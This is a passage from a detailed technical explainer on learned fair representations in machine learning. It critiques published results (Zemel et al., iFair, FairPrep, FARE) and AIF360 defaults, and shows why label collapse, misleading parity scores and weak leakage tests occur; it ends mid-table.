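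This also suggests that the reported figures were calculated from scores. The printed formulas are consistent with this, since accuracy is one minus the average distance between the label and ŷ, which the paper defines as the predicted score. However, Louizos and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original paper, say the 2013 discrimination measure uses yes-or-no predictions.

Giving everyone the more common label would have matched or beaten the method on all three measures and all three datasets. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because this definition of accuracy penalises uncertainty. A score of 0.41 for a borrower with bad credit counts as only 59% correct, although a cut-off of 0.5 would give the right label. The scores may therefore rank people better than we would expect from the accuracy figures.

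Zemel and colleagues evaluated the predictions but did not publish a relabelled dataset, so their results are not evidence that replacing the labels with predictions produces good training data.

### How well the method hid group membership

To check how much information about group membership remained, Zemel and colleagues trained a predictor to guess each person's group from their prototype assignments. On all three datasets, its accuracy was much closer to 0.5, the level expected from random guessing, than the accuracy of a predictor using the original features.

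The check was less demanding than it looks, because the predictor was a weighted average of the assignments. The guarantee means that such a predictor gives both groups the same average guess whenever Lz is 0, even if another kind of model could tell the groups apart. Zemel and colleagues acknowledged that the result was specific to their way of predicting the group.

They also reported that the groups' average assignments on Adult differed by at most 0.0027 for any one prototype. Small differences like this can add up across prototypes. With 50 prototypes, for example, the bound above would allow a gap of up to 0.0675 in average scores, though the actual gap was probably much smaller.

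Louizos and colleagues later ran the method with 50 prototypes. On Adult, it had the highest accuracy and the lowest discrimination of the methods they compared. But in a stronger test, a random forest, which can pick up complicated patterns, could still recover information about people's sex from the representation, even though the averages for women and men were equal. A producer who plans to release the assignments should test them with at least one flexible model.

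### The transfer test

Zemel and colleagues also wanted one representation to serve several prediction tasks. To test this, they removed age from the Adult dataset and trained the method with income as the label and sex as the sensitive attribute. They then predicted age from the prototype assignments with a linear model. Compared with predicting age directly from the features, accuracy fell by less than 7% and discrimination by more than 97%.

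The guarantee predicts the fall in discrimination, since a linear model on the assignments gives the groups nearly equal average scores whatever the task. The small loss of accuracy is more informative, because the guarantee doesn't ensure that the assignments still hold useful information about age. How impressive the small loss is depends on how much better the direct model was than always guessing the more common age group, which the two percentages don't show.

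Age is also related to income, so a representation trained to predict income might keep some information about age. A single transfer task on one dataset does not show that the method works for less closely related tasks. Pouget and colleagues note that much of the later research, including work on neural networks, judged representations mainly on the task used to train them.

### Variants that aim to treat similar people alike

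Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *iFair*, argue that learned fair representations try to satisfy too many goals at once. Their method, also called iFair, keeps the prototypes and the softmax but drops the parity and prediction terms. It minimises

λ Σₙ ‖xₙ − x̃ₙ‖² + μ Σₙ,ₘ [dist(x̃ₙ, x̃ₘ) − dist(x*ₙ, x*ₘ)]²

where x̃ₙ is the reconstructed record, x*ₙ is the original record without its sensitive attributes, and λ and μ set the balance. The second part requires people to be as far apart after the transformation as they were before it, when sensitive attributes are ignored. Two applicants with the same qualifications should therefore get nearly the same representation, whatever their sex. Since the objective uses no labels, the representation isn't tied to one prediction task.

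Lahoti and colleagues compared both methods on Adult, using different rules to choose their settings. Their consistency score compares each person's prediction with the predictions for ten neighbours. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | AUC | Gap in favourable predictions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Learned fair representations, chosen for AUC | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
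| Learned fair representations, chosen for consistency | 0.51 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| iFair, chosen for AUC | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| iFair, chosen for consistency | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The results depended more on the selection rule than on the method. When chosen for AUC, learned fair representations left a wider gap between women and men than the original data did. When chosen for consistency, both methods became almost useless for prediction, as they also did on COMPAS and German Credit. Lahoti and colleagues conclude that iFair offers the better compromise overall, but on Adult its smaller gap and slightly higher consistency came with considerably worse predictive performance.

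Another limitation of iFair is that it relies on the remaining features to measure how similar people are. If discrimination has lowered women's recorded savings, preserving the distances between people will also preserve that disadvantage. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019), by the same team, addresses this by adding outside judgements about which people are equally deserving. For example, an admissions expert might judge that a student with a slightly lower test score deserves the same treatment as one who could afford to retake the test several times.

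These judgements form a graph that links equally deserving people. The method gives each person a new set of numbers, zₙ, and minimises

(1 − γ) Σₙ,ₘ ‖zₙ − zₘ‖² Wˣₙₘ + γ Σₙ,ₘ ‖zₙ − zₘ‖² Wᶠₙₘ

Wˣ is large for people with similar features, Wᶠ is 1 for people linked in the graph, and γ sets how much the judgements count. The method uses no prototypes. An extra constraint prevents it from mapping everyone to the same point, and standard algebra gives the exact solution. The method learns a formula it can apply to new applicants' features, so they need no judgements.

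When people from different groups are hard to compare, the researchers rank each group separately and link people at the same level across groups. For COMPAS, they linked defendants from different racial groups who were in the same risk band within their own group. This resembles the rank matching in the disparate impact remover and depends on much the same assumption, that people with the same rank in different groups are equally deserving. On COMPAS, the method brought the groups' rates of favourable predictions and their error rates close together, and it predicted about as well as the other representations.

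The trade-off was clearer on a dataset about crime in US communities, where the researchers linked neighbourhoods that residents had rated as similarly safe. The method gave linked neighbourhoods more similar predictions than competing methods did, but it lowered AUC and made predictions less consistent for neighbourhoods with similar recorded features. Neighbourhoods that residents rated as similar did not always have similar recorded features, so the analyst had to decide whether to trust the ratings or the recorded data.

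## Why learned fair representations can give almost everyone the same label

Some software writes the predictions of learned fair representations into the dataset as new labels for other models to learn from. When Oldfield and colleagues ran the method this way on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, it gave between 90% and 100% of the people in each dataset the same label.

### The FairPrep results

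Oldfield and colleagues built the FairPrep benchmark on the AIF360 toolkit. It transforms a dataset, scores the labels before and after, and can then train a model on each version. The table shows how many favourable labels each method left, with the disparate impact ratio in brackets.

| | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 11,687 (0.360) | 2,795 (0.788) | 700 (0.897) |
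| Reweighing | 11,687 (1.000) | 2,795 (1.000) | 700 (1.000) |
| Disparate impact remover | 11,687 (0.360) | 2,795 (0.788) | 700 (0.897) |
| Optimised pre-processing | 12,330 (0.816) | 2,793 (0.906) | 694 (0.927) |
| Learned fair representations | 4,664 (0.601) | 161 (0.786) | 1,000 (1.000) |

On Adult and COMPAS, reweighing and optimised pre-processing both came closer to parity than learned fair representations did, and they kept the number of favourable labels close to the original.

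| | Adult, before | After | COMPAS, before | After | German, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.239 | 0.095 | 0.530 | 0.031 | 0.700 | 1 |
| Statistical parity difference | −0.195 | −0.043 | −0.135 | −0.008 | −0.075 | 0 |
| Consistency | 0.719 | 1 | 0.595 | 1 | 0.661 | 1 |
| Empirical difference | 1.022 | 0.509 | 0.317 | 0.249 | 0.239 | 0.798 |

Oldfield and colleagues conclude that the method achieves ideal fairness scores but makes the data unrealistic and possibly unusable. The German Credit data is certainly unusable, because everyone now has the same label. It is reasonable to predict that the Adult and COMPAS data would be unusable too, but they did not test this. The only models they report are logistic regressions trained on the original and reweighed versions of Adult.

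The claim about ideal scores is true only of German Credit. On Adult and COMPAS, the ratio is still below the 0.8 threshold after the transformation. Oldfield and colleagues' table shows 4,664 favourable labels left in Adult and 161 in COMPAS, although they write that the method often removed all of them from these two datasets.

The paper gives one result per dataset and does not state the settings used, so the table shows that the method can fail in this way but not how often. Adult, COMPAS and German Credit are also poor datasets for comparing methods, according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), which proposes a standard form for documenting fairness methods.

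### How many labels changed

The totals alone set limits on how many people got a new label. Let F be the number of favourable labels before, G the number after, and B the number of people who had one both times. Then

changed labels = (F − B) + (G − B)

On Adult, 11,687 people were labelled high-income before and 4,664 afterwards. At least 11,687 − 4,664 = 7,023 labels changed, which is the number if all 4,664 already had that label. If none of them had it before, 11,687 + 4,664 = 16,351 labels changed.

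| | Fewest possible changes | Share of all labels | Changes massaging would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7,023 | 14% | about 4,210 |
| COMPAS | 2,634 | 50% | about 225 |
| German Credit | 300 | 30% | 32 |

Massaging would also have reached parity on all three datasets. On COMPAS, learned fair representations changed at least eleven times as many labels as massaging would have, but did not change the ratio.

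The method's labels for COMPAS match the original records less well than a single label for everyone would. Giving every defendant the favourable label would have changed 2,483 labels, while the method changed at least 2,634.

### A low base rate shrinks the gap

On COMPAS, the ratio barely moved, from 0.788 to 0.786, while the difference shrank from −0.135 to −0.008. A short formula connects the two scores:

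difference = −(1 − ratio) × the better-off group's rate

If the ratio between two groups' rates of favourable labels stays the same, the difference between those rates shrinks in proportion to the better-off group's rate. The published figures imply that the better-off group's rate fell from about 0.64 to 0.037, and the disadvantaged group's from about 0.50 to 0.029. The better-off group is still about 27% more likely to get the favourable label, but the gap has shrunk from about 14 percentage points to less than one because so few people in either group now get it.

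The ratio also becomes unreliable when favourable labels are this rare. The figures are consistent with about 38 people in the better-off group and 123 in the other having the favourable label. If eight of those 38 had lost it, the ratio would have been almost exactly 1.

Most of the improvement on Adult also comes from the fall in the base rate. If the number of high-income labels had dropped to 4,664 while the ratio stayed at 0.360, the difference would have shrunk from −0.195 to about −0.078. The remaining change, to −0.043, came from treating women and men more alike.

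The scores imply that the share of women labelled high-income fell from 10.9% to about 6.6%, or from about 1,770 women to 1,070. The gap narrowed because the share of men fell further, from 30.4% to about 11%. Anyone who sees only the parity difference would probably assume that women's rate had gone up, so a parity difference should always come with each group's rate before and after.

### Perfect consistency is easy to get

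A consistency of 1 looks like strong evidence that similar people received similar labels. But the score rises automatically as labels become more uniform. If a share b of the records have the favourable label and those labels are spread at random, the expected consistency is about

1 − 2b(1 − b)

Random labels would score about 0.83 at Adult's new base rate of 0.095, well above the real labels' 0.719, and about 0.94 at COMPAS's new base rate of 0.031.

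Another effect probably accounts for the rest. The version of Adult that AIF360 prepares for these methods keeps only sex, race, age by decade and nine bands of education. These allow at most 252 combinations, so most records have many exact copies. A learned mapping gives identical records identical scores, and therefore identical labels, so people automatically get the same label as their nearest neighbours. The real labels of identical records can differ, because two people of the same age and education can earn very different amounts.

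Consistency can therefore be perfect even when the groups receive favorable labels at very different rates. In one run of AIF360's method on this version of Adult, consistency rose from 0.742 to 1.000 while the parity difference widened from −0.197 to −0.215. A team that checked only consistency would have counted the run as a success.

The disparate impact remover left all of these scores unchanged. It does not change labels, so it could only have affected consistency, which depends on which records are neighbours. Consistency stayed the same to three decimals on all three datasets, which suggests that the edits rarely changed which records were close to each other.

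### The "empirical difference" does not measure fidelity

Oldfield and colleagues interpret high values of the empirical difference as a sign that the method gained fairness at the expense of data fidelity. They describe the score only as the disparity of a chosen metric between groups. Its published values fit the following formula, which takes whichever label y gives the larger result:

empirical difference = max over y of |ln [p(y | d) / p(y | a)]|

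p(y | s) = (records in group s with label y + 0.5) / (size of group s + 1)

Adding 0.5 to each count, known as smoothing, avoids dividing by zero when a group has no records with a certain label.

The formula compares the two groups within the same dataset, so it cannot measure how much the new data differs from the old. On COMPAS, its value fell from 0.317 to 0.249 even though at least half of the labels had changed.

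It rose only on German Credit, and there the increase is an effect of the smoothing. After the transformation, nobody has bad credit, so the smoothed rates of bad credit are 0.5/311 for women and 0.5/691 for men. The score is then

ln(691 / 311) = 0.798

which is the published figure. It depends only on the numbers of women and men. With 500 of each, it would have been 0. The conclusion that the method damaged the data is still right, but the evidence for it is in the label counts.

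### How AIF360 turns scores into labels

Bellamy and colleagues designed AIF360 so that a pre-processing method takes in a dataset and returns a modified one. This design makes it easy to overlook that learned fair representations change the labels as well as the features.

1. Learn the prototypes and their scores from the training data.
2. Calculate each person's assignments to the prototypes.
3. Replace the person's features with the reconstruction, the weighted average of the prototypes' features.
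4. Calculate the person's score, the weighted average of the prototypes' scores.
5. Set the new label to 1 if the score is above a threshold, which is 0.5 by default, and to 0 otherwise.

The method does not use the original label after training, so if a woman earned $60,000 and her score is 0.4, the new dataset lists her as low-income.

A prediction threshold of 0.5 is common, but it does not preserve the base rate. In the Adult dataset, few combinations of age, education, sex and race make a high income more likely than not. Even an accurate model would therefore predict a high income for fewer people than the 23.9% who have one. Averaging over prototypes makes high scores even rarer.

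Suppose five prototypes have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.55. A person assigned equally to all five scores 0.24. A person assigned 0.4 to the highest-scoring prototype and 0.15 to each of the others scores about 0.32. To score above 0.5, a person would need more than 0.8 on the highest-scoring prototype, even if the rest went to the second-highest, and very few people will be that close to a single prototype.

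### Why everyone can end up with the same score

The parity term penalizes differences between the groups' average assignments. The method can remove these differences by finding and leaving out the details that reveal a person's sex, but a much simpler way is to assign everyone equally to every prototype. With five prototypes, each assignment is then 0.2, so the averages for women and men are identical and the parity term is exactly 0.

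Everyone then has the same score, the average of the prototype scores. The prediction term is smallest when that score equals the base rate. On Adult, the base rate is 0.24, which is below the threshold, so everyone is labeled low-income. On German Credit, it is 0.70, so everyone is labeled as having good credit. In practice, scores usually still vary somewhat, and a few people end up on the other side of the threshold, as on Adult.

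The 2013 results for the Health dataset fit this account too, since the method seems to have given nearly every patient a score of about 0.16.

COMPAS doesn't fit this pattern. Its base rate is 0.53, so a constant score should have given everyone the favourable label, yet 97% of defendants received the unfavourable one. The base rate may be so close to the threshold of 0.5 that a small error in training decides the label. If everyone's score were 0.49 instead of 0.53, the average log loss would rise by only about 0.003, so minimising the loss does little to keep the score above 0.5. On Adult, a constant score above 0.5 would raise the loss by at least 0.14. This explanation is a guess, since Oldfield and colleagues report neither the scores nor the settings.

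There may also be a more mundane explanation for German Credit. The original file codes good credit as 1 and bad credit as 2, while the log loss assumes that labels are 0 or 1. For y = 2, the loss becomes

−2 log ŷ + log(1 − ŷ)

which keeps falling as the score ŷ approaches 1. If a program passes on the original codes unchanged, training will push everyone towards 1, the code for good credit. Anyone who finds that all borrowers have good credit after the transformation should check the label codes first.

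### The same weights can be too weak or too strong

How strongly the method favours uniform assignments depends on the weights for reconstruction (Ax), prediction (Ay) and parity (Az), and on whether the software sums or averages the reconstruction and prediction losses over all records. Two runs of AIF360's method on 70% of the Adult dataset show how much this matters.

An early version of the toolkit summed the losses across records. With the default settings on 34,189 records, the total loss fell from 20,651 to 15,083 during training. The parity term can never exceed 2, so even with a weight of 50 it could add at most 100, less than 1% of the total. It could therefore have little effect on training, and the gap between women and men widened at every threshold.

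| Threshold | Statistical parity difference |
|---|---|
| Original labels | −0.197 |
| 0.20 | −0.501 |
| 0.30 | −0.358 |
| 0.35 | −0.258 |
| 0.40 | −0.312 |
| 0.50 | −0.215 |

The second run used a later version that averages the losses, with standardised features, ten prototypes and weights of 0.1 for reconstruction, 1 for prediction and 2 for parity. The prediction loss fell from 0.820 to 0.450. Giving everyone a score equal to the base rate would produce a loss of about 0.55, so the model had learned something about income. The parity term hardly changed overall, going from 0.0103 to 0.0095, but it was twice as high in the middle of training.

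With the default weights, this second model would have a loss of 0.94: 0.017 from reconstruction, 0.450 from prediction and 50 × 0.0095 = 0.474 from parity. A model that gave everyone the same score would have a loss below 0.6. If the other weights stay at their defaults, the constant model has a lower loss than the model that predicts income once the parity weight exceeds about 11. A different model might have a lower loss than either, but an optimiser that starts near the constant solution would probably stay there.

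AIF360's older and current documentation list the same default weights. A parity weight of 50 was therefore far too weak to matter in the early version but can be strong enough to cause collapse in the later one. Zemel and colleagues also printed their formulas with sums, but they reached very low discrimination with parity weights no higher than 10, which suggests that their code used averages.

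Other software has different defaults. AIF360 has a second interface, modelled on scikit-learn. Lale, a library for building machine-learning pipelines, wraps AIF360's method. Fairlearn is another open-source fairness toolkit.

| | Prototypes | Ax | Ay | Az | Result of the transform step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360, main interface | 5 | 0.01 | 1 | 50 | New features and new labels |
| AIF360, scikit-learn interface | 5 | 0.01 | 1 | 50 | New features only |
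| Lale | 5 | 0.01 | 50 | 1 | New features only |
| Fairlearn | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Prototype assignments only |

AIF360's two interfaces use the same weights, but by default the main one allows up to 5,000 training iterations and the other only 200. Lale swaps the weights for prediction and parity, so the ratio of parity's weight to prediction's is 2,500 times smaller than in AIF360. Two teams could therefore get opposite results even if both reported using learned fair representations with default settings.

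Fairlearn uses two prototypes by default. A record's two assignments add up to 1, so the second adds no information and the record is reduced to a single number. If the user does not supply the sensitive attribute, Fairlearn leaves out the parity term without raising an error.

### Feature scale and flattened features

The assignments depend on distances, so the units of the features matter. Suppose every feature lies between 0 and 1, and a person's distances to two prototypes differ by 0.1. The assignments are then about 0.525 and 0.475. If most people's distances differ this little, their scores will be nearly the same, whatever the parity weight.

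Features with large values cause the opposite problem. If one prototype has the same loan amount as a borrower and another differs by 1,000 marks, the squared difference is a million, and exp(−1,000,000) is so small that a computer rounds it to 0. Each borrower then belongs entirely to the nearest prototype. Moving a prototype slightly changes no one's assignment, so the optimiser has no gradient to follow and can stop at a bad solution. If the same prototype is nearest to everyone, all borrowers again have the same score.

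In the 2013 version of the method, the learned feature weights could correct for differences in scale if training started close enough to a good solution. Fairlearn stores such weights. AIF360's scikit-learn interface lists only the prototypes and their scores as learned quantities, so its users probably have to scale the features themselves.

The reconstructed features also lose much of their variety, even when the labels do not collapse. In the early AIF360 run on Adult, the first three principal components (the main directions of variation) accounted for 43% of the variance in the 18 columns of the original data. After the transformation, the first three accounted for practically all of the variance in the new data.

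The learned fair representations method reconstructs every record as a weighted average of prototypes. Averages of two points lie on a line, averages of three lie in a plane, and averages of five can vary in at most four independent directions, so five prototypes cannot preserve 18 independent columns, whatever the weights. Using more prototypes allows more variety but gives the method more parameters to learn, which may be too many for a dataset the size of German Credit.

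### Why a gap can remain after the transformation

The parity term equalises only the groups' average scores, so applying a threshold to those scores can still produce unequal labels. This could explain why Adult still had a ratio of 0.601. Suppose 11% of men and 6.6% of women score 0.6. If the remaining men average about 0.196 and the remaining women about 0.215, both groups average 0.24. The parity term would then measure no difference between them, although men would still be much more likely to receive a high-income label.

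When most scores are close together, small differences like these matter more. A group whose scores vary slightly more than the other's will have more members above a high threshold and fewer above a low one. The choice of threshold can determine which group has more members above it, even though that choice is unrelated to what anyone earns.

### Avoiding the collapse

Learned fair representations do not have to give almost everyone the same label. In the iFair paper, Lahoti and colleagues tuned each method's weights with a grid search, which tries many combinations. Learned fair representations and iFair then handled the trade-off between prediction and individual fairness better than the other methods they compared. But both became almost useless for prediction when the weights were chosen for consistency alone. Giving everyone the same label maximises consistency, and any score with that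 property is a bad basis for choosing settings.

In a later experiment with artificial data, Lahoti and colleagues trained logistic regressions on two-dimensional representations. With learned fair representations, both groups received favourable predictions at nearly the same rate. However, the method did not place the deserving members of one group near those of the other, whereas Lahoti and colleagues' own pairwise method did. So even when a method avoids giving almost everyone the same label, the favourable predictions may not go to the people who deserve them.

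The most important precaution is to keep the original labels. AIF360's scikit-learn interface, Lale and Fairlearn don't change them, and users of AIF360's main interface can copy them back into the transformed dataset. A model then learns to predict the actual outcomes from the new features. The original labels lack the apparent parity of the new ones, so the team has to measure the gap between groups in the model's predictions. Keeping the original labels also doesn't fix collapsed features, because a model can't distinguish people whose records have become identical.

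Another option is to use the method's scores directly as predictions, as AIF360's documentation suggests. The method then serves as a fair classifier, and no one has to treat its output as a record of the past. A team can test the predictions against the original labels and easily spot a model that predicts the same label for everyone.

Before training, the team should code the labels as 0 and 1 and standardise each numerical feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. It should calculate both values from the training data and use the same ones for new records. Standardising puts savings and age on a similar scale, though the team may still want some features to count more than others.

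The weights need a search, with several random starts for each combination. The software should print the three loss terms separately, because the total does not show which one dominates. A useful benchmark for the prediction loss is the loss of a constant score equal to the base rate b:

−b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b)

Predicting the base rate for everyone gives an average prediction loss of about 0.55 for Adult, 0.69 for COMPAS and 0.61 for German Credit. If a model's average loss on validation data is no lower than that, its scores contain no useful information about the label, and the team should discard the model even if its parity term is 0.

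If the team still wants new labels, it should look at the distribution of scores before choosing a threshold. AIF360 keeps the scores alongside the labels, so the team can try other thresholds without retraining. A sensible starting point is the threshold that preserves the base rate, which on Adult would give the high-income label to the 23.9% of people with the highest scores. It may be impossible to match the base rate exactly on coarse data, because everyone with the same features has the same score, so their labels all change together. This may also be why the gap in the early AIF360 run narrowed, widened and narrowed again as the threshold changed.

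Changing the threshold can restore the number of favourable labels, but it can't recover the information lost from the scores. If nearly all the scores on Adult lie between 0.238 and 0.242, a threshold of 0.240 will produce a plausible base rate by giving different labels to people whose scores are almost the same.

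## Neural representations and their use for tasks they were not trained on

Most methods developed after 2013 replace the prototypes with an encoder, a neural network that turns each person's record into a list of, say, 50 numbers. An encoder can combine features in almost any way, so its output can hold far more detail than a weighted average of a few prototypes.

The objective still combines up to three terms, for parity, reconstruction and prediction. The prediction term covers the proxy task, which is the task used in training. The methods differ mainly in how they measure the information about group membership that remains in the representation. According to Pouget and colleagues, many prominent methods omit the reconstruction term, so nothing in their training preserves details that might help with a transfer task, which is any task the producer did not train on.

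### The variational fair autoencoder

An autoencoder pairs an encoder, which compresses a record x into a representation z, with a decoder, which rebuilds the record from z. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder produces a probability distribution for each person, and the software draws z from it. Louizos and colleagues also give the decoder the person's group, s, so z does not need to carry that information. For each record, the basic version maximises

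E[log p(x | z, s)] − KL(q(z | x, s) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the person's distribution q close to a fixed bell-shaped distribution p(z) that is the same for both groups.

This version can fail when the label is strongly related to the group, because removing information about one may remove information about the other. The full model therefore also uses the labels in training. But labels related to the group can bring group information back into z, so the researchers add a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy:

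MMD = ‖average of ψ(z) in group d − average of ψ(z) in group a‖²

Here ψ turns z into a long list of non-linear functions of z. The 2013 parity term compares only average assignments, while MMD, with a suitable ψ, is 0 only if the groups' whole distributions match. In the earlier example, where women's assignments were all 0 or 1 and every man's was 0.5, the average squared assignment is 0.5 for women and 0.25 for men, and MMD would detect that difference.

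On Adult, the new method removed more of the information about sex than the 2013 method did. The Health results are less useful because the classifiers seem to have predicted the more common label for everyone.

In a test on photographs of 38 people, the attribute to remove was the direction of the light. Accuracy at identifying the person rose from 78% to about 85%, since the lighting had only been a distraction. A linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the lighting fell from 96% to 57%. Removal was still far from complete, because guessing among the five directions would be right about 20% of the time if they were equally common.

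### Adversarial encoders

Edwards and Storkey measure the remaining group information with a second network, the adversary, which learns to guess each person's group from the representation. Their objective is

L = α C(x, z) + β D(s, z) + γ E(y, z)

C is the reconstruction error, E is the error in predicting the label, and D increases as the adversary's guesses improve. Training alternates between adjusting the adversary to increase D and adjusting the rest of the system to reduce L.

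As with the 2013 parity term, giving everyone the same representation would minimise D, so the other terms have to prevent this. Training also depends on keeping the encoder and adversary balanced, because the encoder gets only weak gradients when the adversary is very good and uninformative ones when it is very poor. Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy exceeded 90% and the encoder when it fell below 60%, which sometimes helped. They compared their method with the 2013 one on Adult and on about 100,000 hospital records of diabetes patients, trying 100 settings for each, and reported statistically significant improvements in most cases.

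Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, changed the adversary's objective so that its score directly limits unfairness:

score = share of group d guessed correctly + share of group a guessed correctly − 1

For the best possible adversary, this score equals 1 − 2e, the limit that McNamara and colleagues had proved for any decision rule's parity gap. The limit holds because any rule's decisions can be treated as guesses about group membership, with "man" as the guess for everyone it accepts and "woman" for everyone it rejects. The score of these guesses equals the rule's parity gap (if the rule favours women, the guesses are swapped), and the best adversary scores at least as high. For equalised odds, the adversary also receives the true label and compares the groups separately among people with each label.

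The researchers also tested transfer more thoroughly than the 2013 paper, which had tried only one new task. They used the records of more than 60,000 patients, with age over 70 as the sensitive attribute, and trained the encoder with a reconstruction term instead of a prediction term. They then froze it and trained ordinary classifiers to predict ten medical conditions from its output. Compared with classifiers trained on the original data, the gaps in error rates between age groups fell by about 20% on average, so most of the unfairness remained, and accuracy fell slightly. They also reused the internal representation of a network trained to make fair predictions on the original task, but the results on the new tasks were no fairer than with the representation of a network trained without a fairness penalty.

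A simpler adversary can make training more stable. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric*, use only functions of the form

v(z) = σ(θ · z + μ)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The penalty is the largest difference between the groups' averages of v(z) for any choice of θ and μ. They proved that it is 0 only if the groups' distributions are identical. When the penalty is small but not 0, their guarantees cover averages of the final model's scores and of powers of those scores, for certain classes of model. A lender with a sharp cut-off, or with a model outside those classes, could still produce a larger gap.

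### Testing whether group membership is still recoverable

A leakage test checks how well someone could guess people's groups from the finished representation.

1. Freeze the encoder and transform new records that played no part in its training.
2. On half of them, train several kinds of classifier to predict the group.
3. On the other half, calculate each classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of women and men it identifies correctly.
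4. Multiply the highest balanced accuracy by 2 and subtract 1. The result estimates a parity gap that at least one decision rule can produce.

When groups differ in size, ordinary accuracy can fail to show that a representation reveals group membership. Suppose 10% of the records belong to women, and the representation is a single bit that equals 1 for half of the women and a tenth of the men. Men outnumber women by 9 to 5 even among people with a 1, so the most accurate guess is always "man", which is right 90% of the time, the same as without the representation. But a rule that accepts everyone with a 1 accepts 50% of women and 10% of men, a gap of 0.40. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for women and for men, does detect the difference. Guessing "woman" for a 1 and "man" for a 0 scores (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.7, which corresponds to the gap of 0.40. Madras and colleagues chose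 their objective partly because the usual log loss can mislead an adversary when groups are unequal in size.

The test can prove that a representation leaks information but not that it is safe, because a low result can mean either that the encoder removed the information or that the classifiers were too weak to find it.

A weak adversary is an even bigger problem during training, because the encoder learns to hide only what that adversary can find. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a stronger opponent may later recover some of the bias. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) reports that several studies have found that adversarial training often makes representations look much fairer than they are. As McNamara and colleagues point out, anyone who cares mainly about accuracy also has a reason to run the test with a weak classifier,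 so someone else should do the testing.

A simpler classifier is sometimes a stronger test than a more complicated one. A random forest exposed the leak in the 2013 representation, but in Louizos and colleagues' experiment on product reviews, logistic regression was better than a random forest at identifying a review's product category in all twelve comparisons. A team should therefore test with both, and with at least one neural network or boosted-tree model.

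Even a perfect leakage test does not protect the disparate impact ratio. Suppose 1% of men and no women share a particular representation. The best balanced accuracy could then be as low as 0.505, so no rule can have a gap above 0.01. But a rule that accepts only those men has a ratio of 0. McNamara and colleagues proved a separate limit for the ratio. If η is the highest proportion of men among people with the same representation, any rule that favours men has a ratio of at least

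P(men) × (1 − η) / (P(women) × η)

In German Credit, where 69% of the records belong to men, an η of 0.80 would guarantee a ratio of only 0.56.

### Encoders with certificates

A certificate is an upper limit on the parity gap of every model that anyone could train on the representation. Jovanović and colleagues require it to hold with a stated high probability, to use only the finite dataset the producer has, and to rest on no assumptions about the data distribution or the models consumers will use. The producer must also be able to calculate it on real data and get a value below 1, since a gap can never exceed 1. They argue that no earlier method met all these conditions. Many had a valid formula, but it depended on the best possible adversary, which nobody can find for an ordinary neural encoder.

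*Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) solves part of this problem with two reversible networks, one for each group. Because each network can run backwards, the probability density of any representation z follows from the density of the original records:

p(z) = p(x) × |det ∂x/∂z|, where x is the record that the group's network maps to z

The best adversary guesses the group with the higher density at z. If Δ is the statistical distance between the two groups' distributions, no adversary's balanced accuracy can exceed (1 + Δ)/2. Calculating this bound requires the density of the original records, which the producer has to estimate. Jovanović and colleagues object that a reliable estimate requires restrictive assumptions about the data.

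Their own method, FARE, makes the calculation much easier by allowing only a limited number of different representations. A decision tree sorts people into cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation, the cell's median record. The tree chooses its splits to reduce

(1 − γ) × Gini(label) + γ × (0.5 − Gini(group))

The Gini score is 0 when everyone in a cell is the same and 0.5 when the cell is evenly mixed. The method therefore looks for cells whose members have the same label but come from different groups, and γ sets how much the mixing of groups counts.

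Suppose there are three cells.

| | Share of all women | Share of all men |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Cell 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cell 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A decision rule can't distinguish people within a cell, so it can only choose which cells to accept. The most unfair choice is to accept cell 1 alone, which gives a gap of 0.10, so no model, however complex, can have a larger gap. Because the producer knows the shares only from a sample, FARE calculates confidence intervals for the mix of groups in each cell and uses the worst case within them, which makes the certificate somewhat higher than 0.10.

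Jovanović and colleagues report that these certificates were often close to the gaps measured but not certified for other methods. Tight certificates are harder to obtain on small datasets. If the 1,000 borrowers in German Credit were divided evenly into 20 cells, each cell would hold 50 people, and its proportion of women would be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

The guarantee also requires discarding a lot of detail. Pouget and colleagues say the certificate generally can't be calculated with more than 200 cells. A certified version of Adult would therefore describe its 48,842 people with at most 200 different records.

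### One bit is enough for the proxy task

Researchers usually judge a representation by training a classifier on it to predict the proxy label, then measuring the classifier's accuracy and parity gap. Pouget and colleagues point out that the producer could replace the representation with the classifier's yes-or-no answer and get the same results. This single bit allows only four decision rules (accept everyone, accept no one, follow the bit, or do the opposite), so the producer can estimate the worst possible gap more precisely than it could with the full representation.

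By this standard, the best representation is the output of a fair classifier, and learning it is a roundabout form of in-processing. A producer who wanted to serve many teams would find that this representation is useless to most of them. For example, a bank's marketing team can't learn who might want a mortgage from a bit that records only whether a customer is likely to repay a loan.

The argument does not prove that every method discards everything else. An encoder with 50 outputs may keep some other details by accident, but nothing in its training or evaluation ensures that it does. This loss of information is also harder to notice than the collapse that gave nearly everyone the same label. A one-bit representation can have a balanced mix of labels, a small gap and good accuracy on the proxy task, so the loss can be detected only by testing the representation on a different task.

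### The TransFair benchmark

Pouget and colleagues built a benchmark called TransFair to supply those different tasks. It uses 183,896 records of working Californians from a 2014 census survey, where the sensitive attribute is sex, and 218,415 records from the Health data, where it is being over 60. Each dataset has one proxy task and four transfer tasks. They chose tasks on which a model trained on the original features without any fairness method had a parity gap between 0.05 and 0.5 and clearly beat a model that always predicts the more common label.

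| | Labels that match the proxy | Gap, untreated model | Accuracy, untreated model | Accuracy, commoner label |
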